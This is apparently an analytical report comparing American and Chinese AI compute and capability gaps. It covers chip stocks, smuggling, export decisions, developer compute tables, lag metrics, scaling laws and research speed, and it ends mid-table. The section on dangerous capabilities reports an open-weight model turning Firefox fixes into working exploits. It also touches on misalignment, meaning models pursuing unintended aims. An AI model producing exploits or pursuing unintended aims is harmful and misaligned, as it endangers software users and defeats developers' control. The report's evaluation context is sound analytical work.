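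Smuggling makes even the count by location uncertain. It can show up as a mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can also differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

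In a separate report, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total, which is therefore about 2 million. Worldwide sales by then were roughly 20 million by You's estimate, and a 72% share gives the United States 14.4 million. The ratio of US to Chinese compute is then 7.2 to one. With everything else unchanged, the low estimate of smuggling raises the ratio to nearly 9 and the high estimate lowers it to about 5. Leaving out smuggling altogether raises it to almost 11.

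### Yearly additions and export decisions

The ratio is much higher if one compares the annual output of the two countries' main chip designers. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. They also rate each Huawei chip at about a seventh of Nvidia's best, so they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

The 25-fold figure shows roughly how additions of compute would compare if China had to depend on its own industry. It doesn't mean that the United States is adding 25 times as much compute as China. Nvidia sells to many countries, and American companies also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still rely mainly on Nvidia.

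Suppose one country starts the year with 14 million H100-equivalents and another with 2 million. If the first adds 12.5 million and the second adds half a million, the first has added 25 times as many, but its total rises only from 7 times the other's to 10.6 times. Chips last for years, so even a complete halt to exports would take time to have its full effect.

A decision to allow exports can change the total faster. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more than it could make at home in a year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor. In the example above, three million of them would raise the second country's year-end total from 2.5 million to 5.5 million and lower the ratio from 10.6 to 4.8. If the chips would otherwise have gone to buyers in the first country, the ratio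 would be 4.3.

The type of chip matters as well as the number. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) examined the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of the B300 at half the price. A Chinese company could therefore match a B300 for the same money by buying two B30As. The B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, so a million of them would add more computing power to China's total than 12 million H20s. President Trump refused to let China have the B30A.

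The case for selling H200s to China was partly that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would make export controls less useful. The Council on Foreign Relations disagrees, and expects the performance gap between the best American and Chinese chips to grow from five times to 17 times by 2027. Epoch AI's forecast depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. It expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, for about 99 times as much compute in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

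These forecasts assume that China won't soon be able to make the most advanced chip-making machines. Somala and Bye think China is unlikely to do so before 2030, which leaves Huawei about four years behind until then. Their forecast could be wrong in either direction, since it depends on Chinese engineering and on American decisions that have already changed several times.

### From countries to developers

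The owner of a chip may not be the one using it, so a count of a single developer's compute can't rely on ownership alone. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, around a quarter of the world's total. But it rents many of them to other companies and uses others for services such as recommending videos, so its lab, Google DeepMind, gets much less. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute.

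Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing power that five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving users.

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
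| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. The ratio is almost the same, 1.4, for the electrical power of their data centres, but nearly 2.5 for their reported spending on cloud computing during 2025. You suggests that Anthropic's spending rose towards the end of the year, in which case the year's total would understate the compute it had in December.

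Ratios between companies can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. Starting from the December medians, that contract alone would raise the ratio of Anthropic's compute to xAI's from 1.9 to 4.7, without moving any chips. xAI was building more capacity at Colossus 2 at the same time, so the real change was smaller.

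The most useful count for predicting the next model would include only the chips available for research and training. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between this work and serving users. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese labs, reports that more than half of compute in China goes to serving users, and puts China's usable compute at an eighth of America's. If American developers kept 50% of their compute for research and training and Chinese developers kept 40%, America's 8-to-1 lead in total compute would become a 10-to-1 lead in compute for that work. Neither percentage is well established, and OpenAI's split may not be typical of American labs.

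### Could China catch up by pooling its chips?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has worked out how far a country with fewer chips could compete by giving most of them to a single project. Its *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. But American chips were spread over many companies. Google had about 15% of the world total and OpenAI between 5% and 10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%.

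In the scenario, China starts pooling its compute in 2026, and by 2027 it has two thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, in one national project. The leading American company has 15% to 20% of the world total by then. America has five times as much compute as China, but its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. The AI Futures Project still expects America to stay ahead, and describes its assumptions as generous to China: American compute stays scattered, the export rules stay poorly enforced, and China pools its chips quickly.

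More recent estimates make the argument look stronger at first. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a Chinese project with two thirds of them would have had about 1.3 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, only 1.3 times as many, and used half of them to serve customers. That left about 870,000 for research and training. If the Chinese project served no customers, it could have used one and a half times as much compute for research and training as OpenAI did.

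That comparison didn't stay true for long. You reports forecasts that imply OpenAI's compute will grow roughly fourfold during 2026, to about 7 million H100 equivalents. A project pooling two thirds of China's compute would match that only if the national total reached 10.5 million, five times the total a year earlier. Huawei's 1.5 million new chips, at half an H100 each, would add only 750,000. If those were the only addition, the pooled project would have about 1.8 million at the end of 2026, and OpenAI would lead by 3.8 to one in total compute and about 1.9 to one in research compute. Importing three million H200s would cut the total ratio to 1.8 and put the Chinese project slightly ahead in research. These ratios are rough, because other Chinese chips and smuggling would help China further, but they show how much pooling depends on imports.

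Pooling would also take compute away from users. If more than half of China's compute serves users, a project that took two thirds of the total would need all the compute that doesn't serve users and at least a third of the compute that does. To get it, the government would have to overrule ByteDance and Alibaba, which need their chips for their own products. The visitors to the 14 labs found many companies competing intensely in May 2026, which doesn't look like the start of a single national project.

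The chips are hard to combine. Reaching 1.3 million H100-equivalents would take about 16 sites the size of Horinger, which is already one of China's largest. Many of the chips come from different makers and need different software. China doesn't own the chips that its companies rent abroad, so it can't pool them, and their owners can cut off access. These problems are worst for a single huge training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results. They matter less for research, since separate sites can run separate experiments.

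Finally, the United States can pool its chips too. If it also put two thirds of them into one project, the ratio would return to about seven to one. Some concentration can happen without a government order. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. A Chinese project would then face much larger American developers than those in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

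## Measuring a capability gap: points, months and the choice of scale

Whether the developers with the most compute also have much better models depends on how one measures the difference. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had 337, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, had 323. The two open-weight models look close on this index, at 14 points or about 4% apart. In time they are almost three months apart, because closed models had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier.

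Points don't convert into days at a fixed rate. The best closed models took 84 days to get from Ergo's level to Kimi's, then gained more than twice as many points in the next 93 days. A lag measured in days also grows when nobody releases anything. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind with the same score. An average over many months is therefore a better guide than the figure for any one day.

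### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, are useful for only a year or two. Early models fail nearly all the tasks and later ones solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers several generations of models. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that can also compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *c*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*:

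expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise above that. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 150, 155, 160 and 165 should score about 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Each five-point step in capability adds less to the score than the one before, so a gap between two high scores reflects a larger difference in capability than the same gap near 50%.

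Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the available scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts.

The zero on the ECI scale is arbitrary, because Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Percentage differences between ECI scores are therefore meaningless. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, against 160 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3's score was less than 3% lower, but American models had passed that level about five months earlier. The Stanford AI Index's gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models is also a percentage of a score, and it can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

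ECI scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. At the rate scaling01 finds for OpenAI's models, about 14 points a year, that interval covers seven months of progress, which is also the average lag of Chinese models.

Epoch AI calculates that lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date when the best American model scored no more than one point higher. Between 2023 and 2025 the lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. By December 2025 no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months.

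Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, when the average gap was eight ECI points (90% interval: 7 to 11). To measure the lag, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. Under a stricter rule, which required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would be six months.

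The gap in points has since moved both ways. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five ECI points on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 had 166 points in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's eight-point gain between two versions of one model equalled the average gap between open and closed models that spring. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months.

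### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates of the lag range from about six weeks to ten months. Ihle and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests hacking skills, covers them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from a cybersecurity version of the ECI.

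| Follower | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 | Ihle and colleagues |
| Open-weight models, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | Ihle and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
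| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Cyber tests | 4–7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 5.8 | Raschka |

Both figures for Kimi K3 are from the same week. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was good at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks it had chosen itself, none of which was a serious test of mathematics.

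Developers can also train for the tests. Ihle and colleagues set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5% apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The lag was almost twice as long on benchmarks whose questions are private, which suggests that open-weight developers had tuned their models to the public ones. The longer lag could also be due to how the models were tested, because testers often run open models through outside providers to protect private questions, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath material, which may have helped closed models.

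Most estimates use public release dates, but a lab may have a model for months before the public does. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and released Fable 5, which scores about the same, on 9 June. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, a follower that reached this level on 4 November would seem five months behind based on the public release, but the true lag would be more than eight months. A developer that holds a model back for safety testing makes its lead look smaller. Followers hold models back too, but scaling01 believes that American labs test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the real gap.

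The measured gap also depends on which models count as followers. Although nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, Epoch AI's two averages need not match. They cover different years and use different rules for a tie, and an American open-weight model counts as a follower in one comparison and as part of the American side in the other.

Estimates for one field may not apply to another. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, which put it about six months behind overall and four in cyber. In May, Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). AISI's shorter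 estimate doesn't settle the matter, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought an unusually large jump in cyber skills in April, and the open models AISI tested hadn't yet matched it.

All these figures describe the past, but scaling01 also extended the Chinese trend in ECI scores to estimate when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. The estimate was March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. On Raschka's index, a Moonshot model had passed Fable 5, which is similar to Mythos Preview, by 4 November. That index may favour Moonshot's models, so the forecast could still prove right on the ECI.

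Another extrapolation overestimated how quickly followers would catch up. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until open models' lag reached zero. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found the best open model still three months behind.

### Does the gap close in the long run?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that a developer with a fixed training budget of $1,000 eventually almost catches up with one whose budget keeps growing. They assume that the larger budget grows 3.57-fold a year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the large developer's grows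 14-fold.

Loss, or prediction error, falls more slowly as compute grows. If both developers start with an avoidable loss of 1, the gap after *t* years is:

gap = 3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

The gap peaks at about 0.24 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.10 after ten years and 0.014 after twenty. With an older estimate of the exponent (0.057 instead of 0.155), the gap would take about ten years to peak.

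By the tenth year the large developer spends about $340 million on training. By the twentieth it would have to spend more than $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, so nobody will increase spending at this rate for that long. If spending levelled off sooner, the gap would still shrink, because both developers would then improve at the same rate on a curve that keeps flattening. A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves.

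The same three researchers and two others revised the argument in 2026. Fogelson and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the metric. Let P(C) be a model's performance when its developer has effective compute C, and suppose P changes smoothly and never falls as C rises. The follower's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the leader's by a larger factor *b*, both above 1. They call a metric "meek" if, for all such factors and any starting compute C₀:

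P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Every other metric is "mighty". The first theorem is that any metric with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling and the gap between them must disappear.

Their second theorem covers metrics with no upper bound. If the growth is regular enough (the slope of P against log log C must eventually only rise or only fall), the metric is meek if and only if:

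P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (log log C), which itself grows very slowly. In base 10, log log C is 1 when C is 10¹⁰ and reaches 2 only when C is 10¹⁰⁰.

The boundary lies there because taking the logarithm of bᵗC₀ gives t log b + log C₀. The leader's and follower's logarithms both keep growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking a second logarithm turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, about 0.66 in natural logarithms for growth factors of 14 and 3.9. If performance is instead proportional to log C, the difference grows by the same amount every year. A third theorem extends the classification to compute that grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

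Whether a capability gap grows or shrinks can depend on the metric. Every benchmark with a top score of 100% is meek. But the ECI, a capability index estimated from many benchmarks, is mighty, because it rises roughly in line with log C, according to research that Fogelson and colleagues cite. A developer whose compute always grew faster than its rival's could therefore extend its lead in ECI points indefinitely, while their scores on any one benchmark became almost equal.

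These theorems apply when the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. If American and Chinese compute grew at the same rate, keeping the ratio at nine, a metric proportional to log C would give a constant gap, equal to log 9 times the constant of proportionality.

### Two engineers

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants as large a share of it as possible to be correct, a measure that can't go above 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish with a tolerable risk of failure, and the length of that task has no upper limit.

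Suppose a task consists of steps, an error in any step ruins the task, and errors are independent. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, a model finishes *n* steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The table compares a leader with a follower that makes twice as many errors, before and after both cut their error rates tenfold.

| Error rate per step, leader and follower | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
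|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 90% and 82% | 693 and 346 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 99% and 98% | 6,931 and 3,465 |

The first engineer sees the difference shrink from nearly nine percentage points to one, and the cheaper model may now be good enough, while the second sees it grow from about 350 steps to almost 3,500. Real errors aren't independent, and models can sometimes correct their own mistakes, so these figures only illustrate how the two measures change.

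Measured task lengths show a similar pattern. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. From METR's data, Mozilla calculates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. If the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. When a closed model manages 12-hour tasks, an open one manages tasks of about seven hours. If the lag were still 4.4 months when closed models reached 48 hours, open ones would manage about 28, and the gap would have grown from about five hours to about 20.

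The value of a compute lead depends partly on what people want from the models. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat humans, though it can still matter in a match against another computer. When customers give contracts only to the developer of the best model, the leader may keep winning them even if its model is only slightly better. Fogelson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about export controls on chips. Controls can preserve a gap where more capability always helps, but where the relevant capability has a ceiling, they only delay a rival whose chips and methods keep improving.

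### Which scale suits dangerous capabilities?

Some dangers depend on whether a model can do a particular thing at all, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do this reliably, further improvement may add little to the danger. The useful measure is then the date the follower crosses that threshold, and the leader's score after that is irrelevant. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it estimated to be six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

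For thresholds like this, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes it as a period in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before others get the same abilities without safeguards. The length of that period seems to depend on the attack. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. AISI also used simulated company networks, in which a model must plan and carry out an entire attack. In one, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few such simulations, and none had active defenders.

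Other dangers have no obvious ceiling. An attacker with a better model may be able to hit more targets, or adapt faster than the defenders can respond. The result of such a contest depends on the difference between the two sides, and a small lead may be enough for either to win.

A low rate of bad behaviour can also mislead when the concern is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Fogelson and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the harm each instance does, which may grow as models become more capable. If a developer halves the rate every year while the harm per instance triples, the safety benchmark score improves each year but the expected harm rises by half.

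## How more compute becomes better models and faster research

A developer with more chips than its rivals can train larger models and run more experiments to find better ways of training them. The gain from larger models follows a well-measured curve that flattens quickly. More experiments could bring a greater gain, but nobody has measured it directly.

### Larger training runs

A model's loss falls as a power law in the compute used to train it:

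L = E + A × C^(−α)

Scaling laws of the form L = E + A·C^(−α) relate a model's loss, L, to its effective training compute, C. E is the unavoidable part of the loss, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, the best-known of these fits, halving the avoidable loss takes about 90 times the compute, which implies an α of about 0.154. Ten times the compute then cuts the avoidable loss by 30%, since 10^(−0.154) = 0.70. Parrack puts a leading American lab's compute at 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, a lead that cuts the avoidable loss by 18%.

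The exponent varies with the training text and with how developers divide that text into units. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments. With that value, ten times the compute removes only 19% of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. Adding compute is also expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a computing cost of about $500 million for current frontier runs and a forecast of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

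A 30% cut may still matter a lot to users. If tasks consist of independent steps, a 30% lower error rate lets models complete tasks 1.4 times as long. But this doesn't explain how fast models have improved. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which would lengthen tasks by only 28% a year, whereas measured task lengths have been doubling in about six months or less. Either better data and methods account for most of the growth in task length, or treating steps as independent leaves out something important.

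Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that, for AI already as good as top professionals, ten times the effective compute gives three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks roughly 300,000th. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better on exams than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. The essay is explicitly speculative, and the improvement varied widely between exams.

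Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. The returns may be lower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses charts in which 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised a score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the second improvement. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a better training method can shift the whole curve. But they suggest that a developer with plenty of compute can get much better answers from a model it has already trained.

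### What the ratio is worth in months

If both sides' compute doubles every six months, the follower will eventually have as much as the leader has now. The wait depends on the ratio:

months = 6 × log₂(compute ratio)

If compute doubles every six months, a tenfold lead in compute is worth about 20 months of growth, and a 3.5-fold lead about 11 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of agreements to pause AI development, assumes this doubling time, which is close to the measured trends. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold lead is worth 17 months.

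Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so America's tenfold lead in computing power seems to have produced about a third of the lag one might expect.

Part of the explanation is that a follower with only the compute the leader had 20 months ago can still use today's methods, so we should expect it to be less than 20 months behind. An Epoch AI essay estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Suppose the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve tenfold, the leader's effective compute grows 40-fold a year, and a tenfold gain takes 7.5 months instead of 20.

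| Yearly improvement in methods and data | Yearly growth in effective compute | Months of lag from a 10-fold lead | Months of lag from a 3.5-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 20 | 11 |
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 13 | 7 |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 7.5 | 4 |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 5 | 3 |

The 7.5-month figure is close to the observed average partly by luck. The estimate of yearly improvement is very uncertain, and the compute ratio wasn't always ten during the years the average covers. The calculation also assumes that followers learn of improvements immediately, and that an improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one. If either assumption is wrong, the expected lag gets longer, which leaves a larger difference from the observed average to explain.

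### Compute against skill in 809 models

A compute lead would also be worth less if some developers simply used their chips much better. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their equation has four parts:

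ln(y / (1 − y)) = compute + period + developer + model

*y* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The compute term rises with the logarithm of training compute. The period term measures improvements that spread through the whole field, and the developer term measures any lasting advantage of one company, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to the individual model.

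Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. That would take a model from 50% of questions correct to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%. Going from 80% to 90% halves the errors, which would take 90 times the compute according to the loss curve. Larger runs may also have had better data and more attention from their makers, in which case the regression attributes some of their effect to compute.

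At the frontier, training compute explained 80–90% of performance. Its share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. This is mainly because compute changed far more than anything else. The best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

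Below the frontier, skill mattered much more. Compute explained only 32% of the variation among all 809 models. After adjusting for release period, Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as its models at the 10th. On a mathematics test, the factor was 186. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a fixed, rather low score needed one-fiftieth of the compute of the smallest such model at the start.

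These results support the view that nobody stays at the frontier for long without a great deal of compute. They are weaker evidence about what happens when one side has ten times as much compute as the other. A 5,000-fold increase is 3.7 tenfold steps, while the American lead over China is only one. The 41-fold spread in efficiency is larger than that lead, so a follower with a tenth of the chips could come out ahead if it trained one of its most efficient models and the leader trained one of its least efficient. GPT-4.5 itself was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

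The data also end before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning. In its essay, Epoch AI notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and attributes the improvement to better data.

### Do better methods need large training runs?

A follower gains less from a new method if the method works best at a scale the follower can't reach. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods by training small models in several ways. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The advantage of switching therefore grew with the size of the training run.

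Most later refinements didn't behave this way. When Gundlach and colleagues undid several post-2017 changes in a modern Transformer, the slope of its scaling curve hardly moved. Together, all the refinements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. Combining their results with other research and extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help large runs more than small ones: the Transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text.

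*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also found larger savings from methods that depend on scale, based on a review of published models and tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three methods that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, whereas the Transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 on large runs. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, looked unimportant in 2019 because the researchers who introduced it tested it on models too small to run short of memory. It later became standard in large models, but a developer with few chips might have rejected it.

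Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that methods have kept improving at the same pace even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago. Both may be right. Researchers may not need a full frontier run to recognise a good method, but they need far more compute than a university can provide.

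The leading Chinese developers have that much computing power. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Yet DeepSeek made good use of methods that Josephson says depend on scale. Needing scale probably hurts start-ups and universities more than it hurts a national rival with a tenth of the leader's chips.

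The experiments behind this evidence are small. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in data, which may matter more than improvements in algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, examines nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but cost $73 to train instead of $43,000. It suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from hardware that is six times cheaper, combined with gains of fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better training text. The breakdown is a guess, but the total saving is real, and almost anyone can afford to train a model at this scale.

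Scale-dependence also affects how a compute lead converts into months. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer once, change nothing else, and train ever larger models. Analysts who compare those models with an LSTM will measure a larger gain from methods each year, even though the methods haven't changed. Multiplying that gain by the growth in compute counts part of the compute growth twice. True yearly improvement would then be smaller than it seems, and a tenfold compute lead would be worth more than 7.5 months.

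### How much faster research goes

Research elasticity is the exponent that says how much faster research goes when its compute is multiplied. In Gan's model, the pace of progress is:

pace = productivity × (research compute)^ε

Existing models help with the research, so productivity depends on how capable they are. If two developers have equally capable models, the ratio of their research speeds is the ratio of their research compute raised to the power ε, the elasticity of research speed with respect to research compute. With an elasticity of one half, a 3.5-fold lead in compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, and a tenfold lead makes it 3.2 times as fast. If the exponent were two, as in Lanchester's square law for armies, a tenfold lead would make research 100 times as fast.

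We still can't calculate how long the slower developer will take from a speed ratio alone, because its compute keeps growing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) applies the same model to competing labs. In this model, the race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that would take 18 months at full speed takes 22.1 months if it halves the share of its compute that goes to research.

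The same formula gives the delay for a developer that starts from the same point as the leader but has less research compute and doesn't benefit from the leader's results.

| Research elasticity | 3.5-fold lead: speed ratio | 3.5-fold lead: delay in months | 10-fold lead: speed ratio | 10-fold lead: delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
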